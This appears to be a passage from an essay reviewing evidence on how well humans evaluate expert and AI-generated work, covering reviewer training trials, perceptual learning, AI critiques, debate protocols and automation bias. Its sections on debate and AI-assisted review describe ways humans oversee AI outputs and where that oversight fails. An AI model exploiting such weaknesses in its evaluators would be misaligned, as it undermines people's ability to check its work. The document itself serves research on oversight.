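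Kahneman and Klein cite a review by James Shanteau that sorted professions by how well their experienced members performed. Mathematicians, physicists, accountants, test pilots and livestock judges did well. Stockbrokers, court judges, college admissions officers and intelligence analysts did badly. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were good at some parts of the job and bad at others. Auditors, for example, may be skilled at checking unpaid invoices but much worse at noticing signs of fraud.

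Code review partly meets the conditions. Programs follow strict rules, and a failed test shows within minutes that something is wrong. But this feedback goes mainly to the programmer. Reviewers learn from it only if someone traces the failure back to the review, which is more likely when they work on the same code, as most do. Some errors, such as security flaws, may also go unnoticed for years, so a reviewer who is good at catching faulty logic may have had little chance to learn what security flaws look like. This would fit Braz and colleagues' finding that reviewers did better when the flaw allowed a textbook attack.

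Mathematics is about as regular as an environment can be, but refereeing provides little feedback. If a referee approves a wrong proof, the error may never be found, and there is usually no second referee's report for comparison. Mathematicians probably get most of their feedback from working on their own proofs, when a supervisor finds a gap or an argument fails. Experimental science also has the problem of being less regular, because a careful study can reach a wrong conclusion by chance.

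Judging which research directions will succeed is harder still. It resembles the long-term political forecasting that Philip Tetlock studied, where experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. The results take years, and they depend partly on the judgement itself, as with the typhoid doctor. A direction that experts favour attracts money and talented people, which makes it more likely to produce results, and nobody finds out what a rejected direction would have produced.

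This is a problem for Leike's plan to have people concentrate on evaluating AI safety research. Some of that research produces results that people can test quickly, and experts can learn to judge those results. But judging whether a line of work will make much more capable systems safe requires a long-term forecast.

Simple statistical rules often do better than experts when the available signs are weak, mainly because the rules are consistent. In a review of 136 comparisons, mostly from psychology and medicine, the rules were more accurate in 63, about as accurate in 65 and less accurate in eight. But building such a rule requires many similar past cases with measured outcomes, which new research directions rarely have.

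An expert's confidence is not enough to show that their judgment is reliable. Kahneman and Klein concluded that people feel confident when the information in front of them fits together well, even if it is thin or wrong. A clearly written, internally consistent report with a false premise could therefore be very convincing. A safer test is how often the evaluator has judged this kind of work and then found out whether they were right.

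### Whether judging requires being able to do the work

Scientists, doctors and engineers usually learn to do the work before they judge other people's. If this is necessary, training someone to evaluate the work takes at least as long as training someone to do it.

The proof-reading experiment offers some support for this. Three of the six proofs contained clear mistakes. The mathematicians rejected these in all 36 of their judgements, while the students rejected them in 26 of 54, about the rate expected from guessing. But research mathematicians have read, marked and written more proofs than students, so the comparison can't show which experience mattered. The mathematicians did no better than the students on a proof that earlier researchers had presented as genuine, which five of the 12 mathematicians and seven of the 18 students rejected. Some of the mathematicians' objections to the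 less clear-cut proofs concerned style or unstated assumptions, so the mathematicians may have applied different standards rather than made mistakes.

Research on beginning programmers suggests that people develop some skill in reading code before they can write it well. In *Further Evidence of a Relationship between Explaining, Tracing and Writing Skills in Introductory Programming*, Lister, Fidge and Teague (2009) analysed students' exam answers. Students who wrote code reasonably well could usually trace what a program does step by step and explain its purpose, and those who could not trace code usually could not explain it. However, the students were beginners reading small programs, and explaining working code is easier than finding a subtle fault in it.

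The most direct challenge to the view that people must be able to do technical work to judge it comes from the sociologist Harry Collins, who has studied gravitational-wave physicists since 1972. Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss it as insiders do, which people acquire by talking with practitioners. Collins could not do the physicists' calculations or help build their instruments. To test whether he could still discuss the field as an insider, a physicist put seven technical questions to him and to another gravitational-wave physicist, then sent the anonymous answers to nine others in the field. Seven could not tell which answers came from Collins, and two picked him as the physicist.

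In 2015 Collins ran a larger test, described in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016). Collins, three gravitational-wave physicists, three other physicists from the same department and two social scientists each answered eight new questions. Four other gravitational-wave physicists marked the answers out of 32. The three gravitational-wave physicists who took the test averaged 27, Collins scored 25, the other physicists averaged 19 and the social scientists averaged 17.

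The test also shows how well different markers could judge the answers, since they did not know who had written them. The table compares the average marks they gave to gravitational-wave specialists and to the other physicists. A larger gap means the marker distinguished more clearly between the two groups.

| Who marked the answers | Specialists | Other physicists | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four specialists | 27 | 19 | 8 |
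| Collins | 23 | 13 | 10 |
| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work | 27 | 23 | 4 |
| Two physicists from unrelated fields | 22 | 18 | 4 |
| Two other social scientists | 19 | 17 | 2 |

Collins separated the two groups about as clearly as the specialists did, and much more clearly than the two physicists from unrelated fields, who could presumably do far more physics than he could. Familiarity with the particular field seems to have mattered more than general technical ability. Even the physicists who worked alongside the specialists gave answers that averaged only slightly better than "unconvincing" on the marking scale. The best of them had learned about the subject partly by reading papers for peer review and policy committees. Committees that rely on scientists from neighbouring fields may therefore have less expertise than their members' titles suggest.

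These are small tests of one unusual person, who also designed and marked the second one. The questions called for explanations, not calculations, so Collins could pass without being able to check a derivation. While marking, Collins also mistakenly thought that the physicists were wrong about why a future detector would be underground. Their understanding had changed over the previous decade, and Collins had missed the change because of having spent less time with them in recent years.

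Collins also took a long time to develop his ability to judge. From the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s, he spent more time with gravitational-wave physicists than with any other group, including fellow sociologists. People who don't learn to do the work may still need years of contact with those who do it to be able to judge it.

Collins also learned whose work to take seriously. In 1996 the physicist Joseph Weber published a paper claiming a link between gravitational waves and gamma-ray bursts. None of the physicists Collins asked had read it, because Weber had lost credibility in the field. The paper looked respectable, and an automatic screening program let it through in 2015. Referees and code reviewers also use an author's record to decide how closely to check the work. Such records are less helpful with an AI system that produces both excellent and badly flawed work in the same confident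 style.

Evaluators probably need to be able to do the work for some checks but not for others. Someone who has spent years in a field can tell whether an explanation makes sense or a plan is plausible without being able to do the work themselves. But an evaluator who has to fill in a missing step of a proof, or repeat a calculation to find out which of two answers is right, is doing the work. Doing the work also gives people feedback that they rarely get from judging it. For example, a programmer whose program crashes knows that something was wrong with it.

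### How long training takes

The training lag is the time between starting to train someone and being able to rely on their judgement. Nobody has measured it well for most kinds of technical work, but the usual length of professional training gives a rough estimate.

American doctors typically complete a four-year university degree, four years of medical school, and then three to nine years of supervised hospital training, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Radiologists usually need five years of hospital training, for a total of 13 years. Before they can read mammograms independently, federal rules generally also require them to interpret at least 240 examinations under supervision within six months. They must then read at least 960 every two years to stay qualified.

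Researchers take a median of roughly six years to finish a doctoral programme, according to surveys by the US National Science Foundation. With a first degree, the total is about ten years, and many scientists then spend several more in temporary research posts before they lead their own projects.

Engineers in fields such as construction usually have to earn a four-year degree, work for about four years and pass exams before they can get the licence to sign off on projects. Software companies mostly set their own requirements for senior engineers. In *Developer Fluency*, Zhou and Mockus (2010) followed programmers after they joined a project. The number of tasks they completed each month levelled off within a few months on small and medium-sized projects and within a year on a large one. But when the researchers accounted for task difficulty, they found that the programmers were still improving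 after three years.

These training periods include a lot of learning that has little to do with evaluation, so a course aimed only at evaluation might be shorter. Their length also makes the existing system slow to respond to a shortage. An American student who starts university in 2027 and takes the usual route would begin reading mammograms independently in about 2040.

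## What courses, feedback and practice cases achieve

Researchers have tested courses in evaluation that last from under an hour to a semester. Some greatly improved how well people read medical images, but courses for peer reviewers have achieved much less.

### Courses for reviewers

The *BMJ* trial that sent reviewers papers with planted errors tested whether training helps. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, randomly assigned about 600 of the journal's reviewers to three groups. One attended a full-day workshop on what editors want and how to assess a clinical trial, another received a package of similar material and exercises to work through at home, and the third had no training. Before training, reviewers found an average of about 2.6 of the nine major errors in a paper. The table shows how many each group found in two later papers,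 which also had nine each.

| Group | Two to three months after training | About six months later |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.13 | 2.71 |
| Workshop | 2.96 | 3.18 |
| Home package | 3.14 | 3.37 |

The trained reviewers found nearly one more error than the others in the first of these papers. Their lead had shrunk by the last paper, and it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for earlier scores and multiple comparisons. The lead shrank because the untrained reviewers improved a little, not because the trained ones got worse. The last paper may have been easier, or the untrained reviewers may have benefited from having already reviewed two similar ones.

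Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, is slightly more positive about the same trial. In *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, it estimates that training helped reviewers find 0.55 more errors on average, with a plausible range of 0.2 to 0.9. The averages it uses match those for the last paper reviewed in the trial, so the training may have had a small lasting effect. Cochrane has little confidence in the estimate because it comes from one trial.

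Training also made reviewers more likely to recommend rejection. In the last round, 91% of those who had used the home training package did so, compared with 74% of the untrained group. Rejection was the right recommendation for every paper in the trial, because none was sound. The trial therefore could not show whether trained reviewers had become better at telling sound papers from flawed ones or only more willing to reject papers in general.

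The training did not change how long reviewers spent on a paper. About four in five of those who took it expected their reviews to improve. In a later analysis, Schroter and colleagues found that reviewers were best at spotting biased randomisation, where researchers do not assign treatments by chance. They were particularly likely to miss errors about a study's context.

Longer courses may do better. Rohmann, Wülk and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the researcher-led “Peerspectives” peer review training course*, followed 80 doctoral students in Berlin through an 18-week course with 12 hours each of lectures and workshops. In the workshops, small groups reviewed papers that the *BMJ* was considering, with help from an experienced mentor. Each student also reviewed one paper alone before the course and one after. Two editors rated these reviews from 1 to 5 without knowing which came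 first. The average rating rose from 3.47 to 3.83. Of the 78 students who finished, 46 improved, 18 stayed the same and 14 did worse.

The study had no control group, so some of the gain may have come from other things the students learned that semester. It measured the overall quality of the reviews, not how many errors the students caught. The students' confidence in their ability to review rose from 2.5 to 3.9 on a five-point scale, which looks like a much bigger change than the editors saw. The *BMJ*'s usual reviewers still did better, with 30% of their reviews of the same papers rated excellent, compared with 6% of the students'.

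Pairing beginners with experienced reviewers does not seem to be enough on its own. In *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?* (2012), Houry, Green and Callaham randomly assigned some new reviewers at *Annals of Emergency Medicine* to discuss each of their first three reviews with a senior colleague by email or phone. Rohmann and colleagues list such pairing among methods that have been of limited value.

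Brief instructions can have a large effect when people know how to find an error but aren't looking for it, as happened when Braz and colleagues told code reviewers to look for security problems. Checklists achieved less in that experiment. Cochrane also reviewed two trials, covering 421 manuscripts, in which emails reminding peer reviewers to use reporting checklists had little or no effect on how completely the papers reported their methods and results.

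### Agreeing on standards

Evaluators who know what to look for may still disagree about how good the work is. Employers face this problem when several managers rate staff, and many address it with frame-of-reference training. A trainer explains each quality the raters will judge and describes what good and poor performance look like. The raters then score a practice example, often a video, and the trainer explains what score it should have received and why. A session can take as little as 45 minutes.

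In *Rater training revisited*, Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012) combined the research on this method and concluded that it makes ratings more accurate, although some kinds of accuracy improve more than others. Accuracy in these studies usually means closeness to scores that experts have agreed on, so trained raters may become better judges or may just learn to share the experts' opinions. The difference matters little to a company that wants its managers to apply the same standard, but it matters more in research, where the experts may be wrong.

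Frame-of-reference training has worked less well with some technical experts. In *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, Maniar randomly assigned 47 surgeons to receive the training or none, then had them rate trainees' stitching and knot-tying. The training had no significant effect. The surgeons may already have had similar standards, or the trial may have been too small to detect a modest benefit.

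Evidence on grant reviewers is also uncertain. In *Grant Peer Review*, Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015) tested a short video about the US National Institutes of Health's scoring scale in a trial with 75 public health professors. Those who watched the video used the scale more accurately and agreed with each other more. But Cochrane rated the evidence from a trial of this size and type as very uncertain, and the plausible range included no effect on agreement. Even if the video worked, it taught professors what the numbers on the scale mean, which is easier than teaching them to recognise a good proposal.

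### Many short cases with immediate answers

Doctors learn to read scans and heart traces mostly by seeing patients. This is slow, because rare conditions hardly ever come up and nobody chooses the next patient to suit what the doctor needs to practise. *Accelerating expertise* (Kellman and Krasne, 2018) describes a computer-based alternative called a perceptual learning module, which shows the learner a long series of examples and gives the right answer after each one. The examples vary so much that the learner has to work out which features matter and can't just memorise the pictures.

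In *Mastering Electrocardiogram Interpretation Skills Through a Perceptual and Adaptive Learning Module*, Krasne, Stevens and colleagues (2020) tested a module that taught medical students and junior emergency doctors to read electrocardiograms (ECGs), which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The module contained 415 ECGs covering 15 diagnoses. Learners had 30 seconds to choose a diagnosis from four options, and then saw the correct one with the important features marked on the trace. Diagnoses that a learner got wrong or answered slowly came back sooner. The module dropped a diagnosis once the learner had identified it correctly three times in a row, each time within 15 seconds. The training took an average of 46 minutes for the most senior doctors in the study and 88 minutes for third-year medical students.

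The results below are for 25 students who took the module at the start of their third year. The tests used ECGs that were not in the module.

| Stage | Correct | Correct within 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Test before training | 45% | 26% |
| First 30 training cases | 53% | 34% |
| Last 30 training cases | 81% | 69% |
| Test after training | 80% | 63% |

Much of the improvement lasted. When 110 students took another test, an average of 343 days later, their results suggested a loss of about 13 percentage points a year. At that rate, a student who had gained 35 points would take nearly three years to lose them. Ordinary experience helped far less. Among students who had not used the module, fourth-year students scored about the same as third-year students, despite having completed all their hospital placements in between.

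The more experienced doctors mainly became faster. Before the training, they could usually identify a serious type of heart attack affecting the front of the heart, but they recognised only 64% of cases within 15 seconds. Afterwards they recognised about 90% that quickly. This kind of training can therefore help people evaluate more items in the same time, without the loss of accuracy that radiologists suffered when they simply doubled their speed.

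The study probably overstates what the module would achieve in a hospital. The researchers mostly chose ECGs that showed one clear condition, and did not test whether the doctors made better decisions about patients. No comparison group spent the same amount of time studying ECGs in another way. Kellman, a co-author, holds patents on the technology and founded a company that develops it. *A pragmatic randomised controlled trial of SAFMEDS to produce fluency* provides some independent support. It randomly assigned 27 people to either one-minute sessions with ECG flashcards or their usual teaching, and found a large benefit from the flashcards.

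Chen, HolcDorf and colleagues (2017), in *Perceptual training to improve hip fracture identification in conventional radiographs*, tested how accurate complete beginners could become with practice. They showed students X-rays of hips, half of them fractured, and told them after each answer whether they were right. When students made a mistake, arrows showed where the fracture was. The students started at 56% correct, barely better than guessing, and generally improved as they saw more images. But even after 1,280 images, the average student was less accurate than doctors in their first two years of radiology training.

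The best students did much better. Chen and colleagues estimated that the top five in a group would match qualified radiologists after 1,121 images, or about 52 minutes of practice. They picked the top five using half of the final test and measured their accuracy on the other half, so that lucky guesses would not inflate the result. The result held when they used d′ instead of percentage correct. This suggests that selecting people with an aptitude for a task could matter as much as training them.

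Their experiments also tested two ways of making practice more efficient. Seeing 320 images twice worked as well as seeing 640 different ones, so trainers may not need large collections. But students who practised only on difficult images, seeing 62 hard X-rays four times each, did worse than students who saw 200 of mixed difficulty. Easy examples may help beginners learn what a fracture looks like before they have to find a faint one.

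Hip fractures may be an unusually easy subject. *Perceptual learning in the identification of lung cancer in chest radiographs* points out that Chen's students could do slightly better than chance without training, while other kinds of scan take years to learn. The skill also transfers poorly to different tasks. Kellman and Krasne mention that radiologists are no better than anyone else at finding Waldo in *Where's Waldo?* books. A short module can teach someone to recognise new examples of the same conditions, but each new type of error probably needs its own examples.

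Practice cases may also lead people to expect faults too often. Half of the hip X-rays showed a fracture, and the ECG tests included two examples of every diagnosis. Wolfe's experiments showed that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so newly trained evaluators may do worse at work than in the final test. A trainer could add a last stage in which most cases are sound, so that learners get used to searching carefully and finding nothing.

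### Learning to recognise AI-written text

Recognising AI-written text is a useful test of training because researchers know who or what wrote each passage and can produce as many examples as they need. It is a different skill from judging whether the text is correct.

Untrained people are bad at recognising AI-generated text. In six experiments with 4,600 participants, people judging whether AI had written self-descriptions like those in online profiles were right only 50 to 52% of the time, according to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026). Training people to recognise the output of GPT-3, an early language model, raised accuracy to only about 55%. *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024) describes a study of English teachers whose accuracy rose from 61% to 67% after they looked at some examples and trained themselves.

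Immediate feedback seems to help more. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of texts, one by a person and one by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and asked which was which. Participants began with false ideas about AI writing, for example about how stiff or readable it would be. Those who learned the answer after each choice became better at telling the texts apart and at judging their own ability, which can help evaluators recognize when to ask for help.

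*Is This Book AI-Generated?* reports that people who use AI every day for writing can identify AI-generated non-fiction with high accuracy and point to specific clues. But people who see more human and AI writing mixed together online are no better at telling them apart, and may even come to find AI text more human, according to *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025). One likely reason is that regular users know which text the AI wrote, because they asked for it, while people browsing online rarely find out. Regular users may also differ in other ways, such as how much attention they pay to writing.

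Skill at recognising AI-written text may not last as AI systems change. A person who has learned GPT-4o's writing patterns may not recognise text from a newer system, and anyone can edit out the most obvious signs. Evaluators who learn to catch one system's typical mistakes could face the same problem when the next system makes different ones.

### Whether feedback matters more than instruction

The training programmes with the largest effects gave people many cases and told them the right answers immediately. The table compares gains in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's scores vary. A gain of one standard deviation would move an average person ahead of about 84% of the original group.

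| Training | What it measured | Gain soon afterwards | Gain later |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BMJ* workshop and home package | Quality of reviews | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.1 after six months or more |
| Peerspectives course | Quality of reviews | 0.5 | Not measured |
| ECG module | Correct diagnoses | 0.9 to 3.2 | 0.5 to 1.7 after about a year |

A skin disease module had effects similar to those of the ECG module. *Training pattern recognition of skin lesion morphology, configuration, and distribution* (Rimoin, Altieri and colleagues, 2015) reports gains of 1.1 to 2.2 standard deviations, some of which remained after a year, though the participants had volunteered.

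These comparisons favour the modules. The early gains from the modules and the Peerspectives course are differences between scores before and after training, while the *BMJ* figures compare trained reviewers with untrained ones. The tasks also differ greatly. A learner can classify an ECG in seconds from its shape, but a reviewer looking for a flaw in a clinical trial must work out how patients were chosen, what the researchers measured and whether the results support the conclusions. The modules might have produced much smaller gains if they had tried to teach that skill.

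A fairer test changes the training while keeping the task the same. McCusker and Hauenstein (2017) did this in *Rater training* by separating the parts of frame-of-reference training. Practice in giving ratings made people more accurate, and feedback on that practice improved their accuracy further. Explaining the standards made raters agree with each other more but left them no more accurate than a control group. An organisation that judges its training by how often reviewers agree could therefore think the training is working when it has not made them more accurate. Other experiments with raters have favoured instruction over practice, so this result needs repeating.

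*What We Do and Do Not Know about Teaching Medical Image Interpretation* describes a study of dental X-rays in which students learned more by testing themselves than by spending extra time studying. It also warns that most research evaluates complete courses, so it is hard to tell which part helped. JNCCN 360's *Early Recognition of Malignant Skin Lesions Through Smartphone Application* (2018) reports on an app that shows users thousands of skin lesions and tells them immediately whether they judged each one correctly. Its developers compared it with teaching rules, such as checking whether a mole is asymmetrical or has an irregular border, and the app produced better results.

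Feedback has not always worked, however. Cochrane found one trial in which 41 grant reviewers received either individual feedback on their scoring or general information about how to score, and the individual feedback made little or no difference to how well they agreed. Such feedback can show reviewers that they score more harshly than their colleagues, but not which proposals would have led to good research.

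Some tasks also seem to require instruction. Chen and colleagues suggest that the radiology trainees may have stayed ahead of the average student because they had learned rules and concepts as well as seen images. Krasne and colleagues likewise intend their module for people who already understand how the heart works. A person who doesn't know why a trial needs randomisation would struggle to learn it from papers marked "flawed" or "sound" without some instruction, such as an explanation of each error.

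On this evidence, people need enough instruction to understand what they are looking at. After that, more explanation seems to add little, but practice on cases with known answers can produce large gains, at least on tasks people can learn to do by recognition.

### Where practice cases are hard to build

Practice cases need reliable answers. Surgeons had confirmed the hip fractures, so the students received correct feedback even on X-rays that a radiologist might have misread. Two emergency physicians had confirmed the ECG interpretations, which is weaker evidence because two experts can make the same mistake. Learners who trained on the physics problems with faulty answer keys would sometimes have been told that a correct answer was wrong.

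Software companies could build practice sets from their own records. They often know which past changes caused a failure, and could ask reviewers to judge past changes before showing them what happened. But some of the changes marked as sound would contain errors that nobody had found yet, so a reviewer who spotted one would be marked wrong. Trainers can plant errors so that they know the correct answer for certain, but planted errors may be easier to notice than the ones programmers and AI systems make, or different in other ways.

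Time is another obstacle. Seeing 1,121 hip X-rays took about 52 minutes. Reviewing the same number of code changes at 20 minutes each would take 374 hours, or more than nine working weeks. Refereeing that many mathematics papers at nine hours each would take about 10,000 hours, or five years of full-time work. Larger pieces of work may teach more per case, so a referee might need far fewer, but the practice would still take longer than an afternoon.

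Trainers could shorten the exercises by breaking the work into parts. A mathematics student might see two neighbouring lines of a proof and decide whether the second follows from the first. Experienced mathematicians made this kind of check most often in Inglis and Alcock's study. A programmer might look for one type of flaw in twenty lines of code. Learners could answer hundreds of these exercises a day, but they would not learn to notice that a proof is missing a case or that two parts of a program do not work together, so they would still need to practise on complete pieces of work.

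People who judge research plans have to wait years to learn whether they were right. Trainers can use old plans whose results are now known, if the learners have not heard of them. However, these plans can show only which approved projects failed, not which rejected ones would have succeeded. They would also teach learners what made projects succeed in the past, which may be a poor guide in a fast-changing field such as AI safety.

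## What AI assistance does to human judgement

AI systems can also help evaluators while they work. An assistant can write a critique, argue both sides of a question, collect evidence, give its own verdict or take over the easier cases. Some of this help makes people more accurate, some saves them time, and some only makes them more confident.

### Written critiques

An AI critique lists possible flaws, and the evaluator reads it alongside the work to decide which objections are right. In 2022 Saunders and colleagues trained language models to write critiques for human evaluators, with promising results. But Recchia and colleagues point out in their FindTheFlaws paper that tasks such as summarising a text are simple compared with finding a flaw in expert reasoning.

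In 2024 McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT, a model that looks for bugs in code. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that CriticGPT did better than individual people, but that people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. AI critics face the same trade-off as human evaluators between catching real problems and raising false alarms, which someone has to spend time dismissing.

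A critique can also give the right verdict for the wrong reason. The FindTheFlaws collection includes arguments with the correct conclusion that a program is faulty but the wrong description of the fault. A reviewer who trusted such an argument would be right to reject the program but would ask the programmer to fix the wrong thing.

In a much larger trial, reported in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) randomly selected half of the roughly 45,000 reviews at ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference, to receive AI feedback. The AI system read each selected review and the paper, then privately suggested improvements to the reviewer. It could suggest making a vague criticism more specific, point out that the paper already answered a question, or object to a rude remark.

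Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group. Two researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time, but all 100 came from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions. Neither reviewers' average scores nor the share of papers accepted changed significantly.

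The trial shows that AI feedback can lead reviewers to write more clearly, but not that it helps them catch more errors. Thakkar and colleagues did not measure this, and they designed the system not to add new criticisms. The system also rarely pointed out reviewers' misunderstandings, because it was allowed to do so only with certainty and a quoted passage as proof.

### Two AIs arguing opposite sides

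In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose.

Early results on debate depended on whether the debaters had information that the judge lacked, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger AI models also helped weaker judges in this situation, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped further. But when there was no hidden text, judges who saw a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered alone. Code reviewers and referees are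 closer to this second situation, since they can see the whole work.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on people with strong opinions. They recruited 34 people who accepted mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, and asked them to judge whether claims about the disease were true. Two copies of GPT-4o argued for three rounds, citing scientific sources, and the judges could question both. Accuracy rose from 63.2% before the debates to 70.1% afterwards. With a single AI adviser, which argued for a randomly assigned answer, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%. Judges who started with the right answer kept it only 49% of the time when the adviser argued for a wrong one.

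Debate looks better when it is compared with an adviser that is wrong half the time than when it is compared with a normal assistant, which chooses the answer it thinks is right. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) wrote that they knew of no published test in which any such method had helped human judges more than a leading AI model's own answer did. In their first experiment, an AI model was right on 75% of difficult questions. People who could chat with it were right on 69%, and those who also saw it argue for both answers were right on 73%.

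Carro and colleagues tested debate between two copies of a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, on questions about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. They chose participants so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate, and was about 50% after advice from a single adviser. But each question had two possible answers, so people who started at 41% would also have improved, to about 50% on average, by guessing at random. The percentages also imply groups of only about 90 and 80 people, too few to rule out chance as the cause of the difference between debate and advice.

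The same study found that judges who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, though only 28% of judgements were that confident. Groups were also more accurate than individuals when the researchers combined their members' votes, reaching 65.3% accuracy when the votes of more confident members counted for more. Discussing the question after the debate did not help. Weaker AI models did not benefit from debate as reliably as people did, so the results for human judges may not apply to automated ones.

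### Evidence, verdicts and confidence scores

An assistant can also look up relevant facts and leave the conclusion to the evaluator. Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, compared this with other kinds of help for checking whether sentences written by an AI are accurate. Their assistant broke each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. It also gave a confidence score, based on how often it reached the same verdict when run 50 times.

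The researchers showed separate groups of people different parts of this output. They focused mainly on 280 sentences where the assistant's confidence was 62% or lower. The assistant was right on only 60.5% of these, so following it blindly would have been a poor strategy.

Showing the search results and quotations, without the reasoning or verdict, was the only kind of help that significantly improved people's accuracy on these sentences. When the assistant's hidden verdict was right, the evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, people scored 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, a difference that could be chance. People who also saw the reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the assistant was right. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help, which roughly cancelled out the gain.

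People who saw only a verdict and a confidence score still followed wrong verdicts too often, even though the score was fairly accurate and showed that the assistant was unsure. Seeing arguments for both answers had almost no effect, and Jain and colleagues suspect that people may have ignored the arguments.

As people became more experienced, their average accuracy without help on the full set of 1,918 sentences rose from 75.1% in the first round of experiments to 82.7% in the last. By then the evidence no longer helped them on the uncertain sentences, and the full output, with its verdict and confidence score, made them less accurate than they were alone. An organisation that trains its evaluators should therefore keep testing whether its AI tools still help them.

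Even a long search for evidence may not help someone who already knows the AI's answer. In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to help them check its answer.

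People with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 itself was right 75% of the time, so the participants, who spent about 1,700 hours on research in total, did no better than if they had accepted every answer immediately.

The research had some effect, since people moved towards GPT-4's answer less strongly when it was wrong. But on average they became more confident in its wrong answers too. Many reasoned that the AI must be right because they had found nothing that contradicted it. One wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." This is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. The lists were also not very good, as experts thought only 39% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

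These participants were not experts, and a surgeon would probably have noticed more of the mistakes about surgery. But a software engineer reviewing code in an unfamiliar language could miss mistakes in the same way. Finding no problem is good evidence that the code has none only if the engineer would probably have noticed one.

### Automation bias

Automation bias leads people to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong and to miss problems that the machine does not flag. The psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 and found both mistakes in experts as well as beginners.

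Recent experiments with doctors and teachers support this. DHInsights reports on a study in which an AI wrongly sorted fictitious patients by how well they would respond to treatment, and doctors then treated them. The doctors could see how each patient did, but in one experiment they failed to notice that the treatment did not work at all. They were no better at spotting the AI's mistakes than the lay people in an earlier study.

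*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether people correct an error less often simply because they think an AI made it. The researchers showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10, and told some that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI had. A checklist showed which of the five answers were correct, so the right mark was easy to work out. The right mark was 8 for some teachers, which made the 5 too harsh, and 2 for others, which made it too lenient.

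When the mark was too harsh, the teachers' own marks were on average 1.38 points from the correct one if they thought a colleague had given it, and 1.58 points if they thought an AI had. After adjusting for other differences, such as age and subject, the researchers estimated that the AI label increased this error by 0.30 points, or 22%. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

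Seeing a mark at all affected teachers more than whether it was labelled as a person's or a machine's. Teachers who saw a mark that was three points off, and believed a colleague had given it, still ended up 1.4 points off despite having a checklist. Reviewers who want an independent judgement may therefore do better to form their own view before seeing another person's or a machine's.

It is unclear why the AI label mattered only for harsh marks. Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the effect to teachers seeing the AI as competent, but this is hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers rated the AI less able than a human marker in both situations. Younger teachers and those more confident with technology seemed to defer to the AI more, though the differences between groups were uncertain.

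Warning people that an AI could be wrong may help a little. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, 93% of people who were warned later said they had noticed errors, compared with 82% of those who were not. But people who followed the AI's bad advice more often also found the AI more helpful, so asking evaluators whether they like a tool is a poor way to find out whether it improves their judgement.

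### Why the pair can do worse than the AI alone

In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the pair did worse than whichever was better alone, as Recchia and colleagues report. The pair usually beat both the person and the AI when the person was the better of the two, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The losses came mainly in decision-making tasks, while pairs tended to do better at creating content. The studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no clear overall effect.

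A good evaluator can make a better AI's answers less accurate. The evaluator from earlier catches 80% of flawed items and flags 10% of sound ones. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and the evaluator switches the AI's answer whenever it looks wrong. The table shows what happens to 1,000 answers.

| AI's answers right before review | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Answers right after review |
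|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 160 | 80 | 88% |
| 90% | 80 | 90 | 89% |
| 95% | 40 | 95 | 89.5% |
| 99% | 8 | 99 | 89.9% |

The review helps only if the AI is wrong more than about 11% of the time. The evaluator could adapt by switching fewer answers. Someone equally able who wrongly flagged only 2% of right answers would catch 53% of the wrong ones, raising an AI's accuracy from 95% to 95.7%. But even this evaluator would slightly lower the accuracy of an AI that was right 99% of the time. Overruling the AI is most damaging when nobody checks the correction. If a flag leads to a careful second look instead, a false alarm wastes time but may not spoil a good answer.

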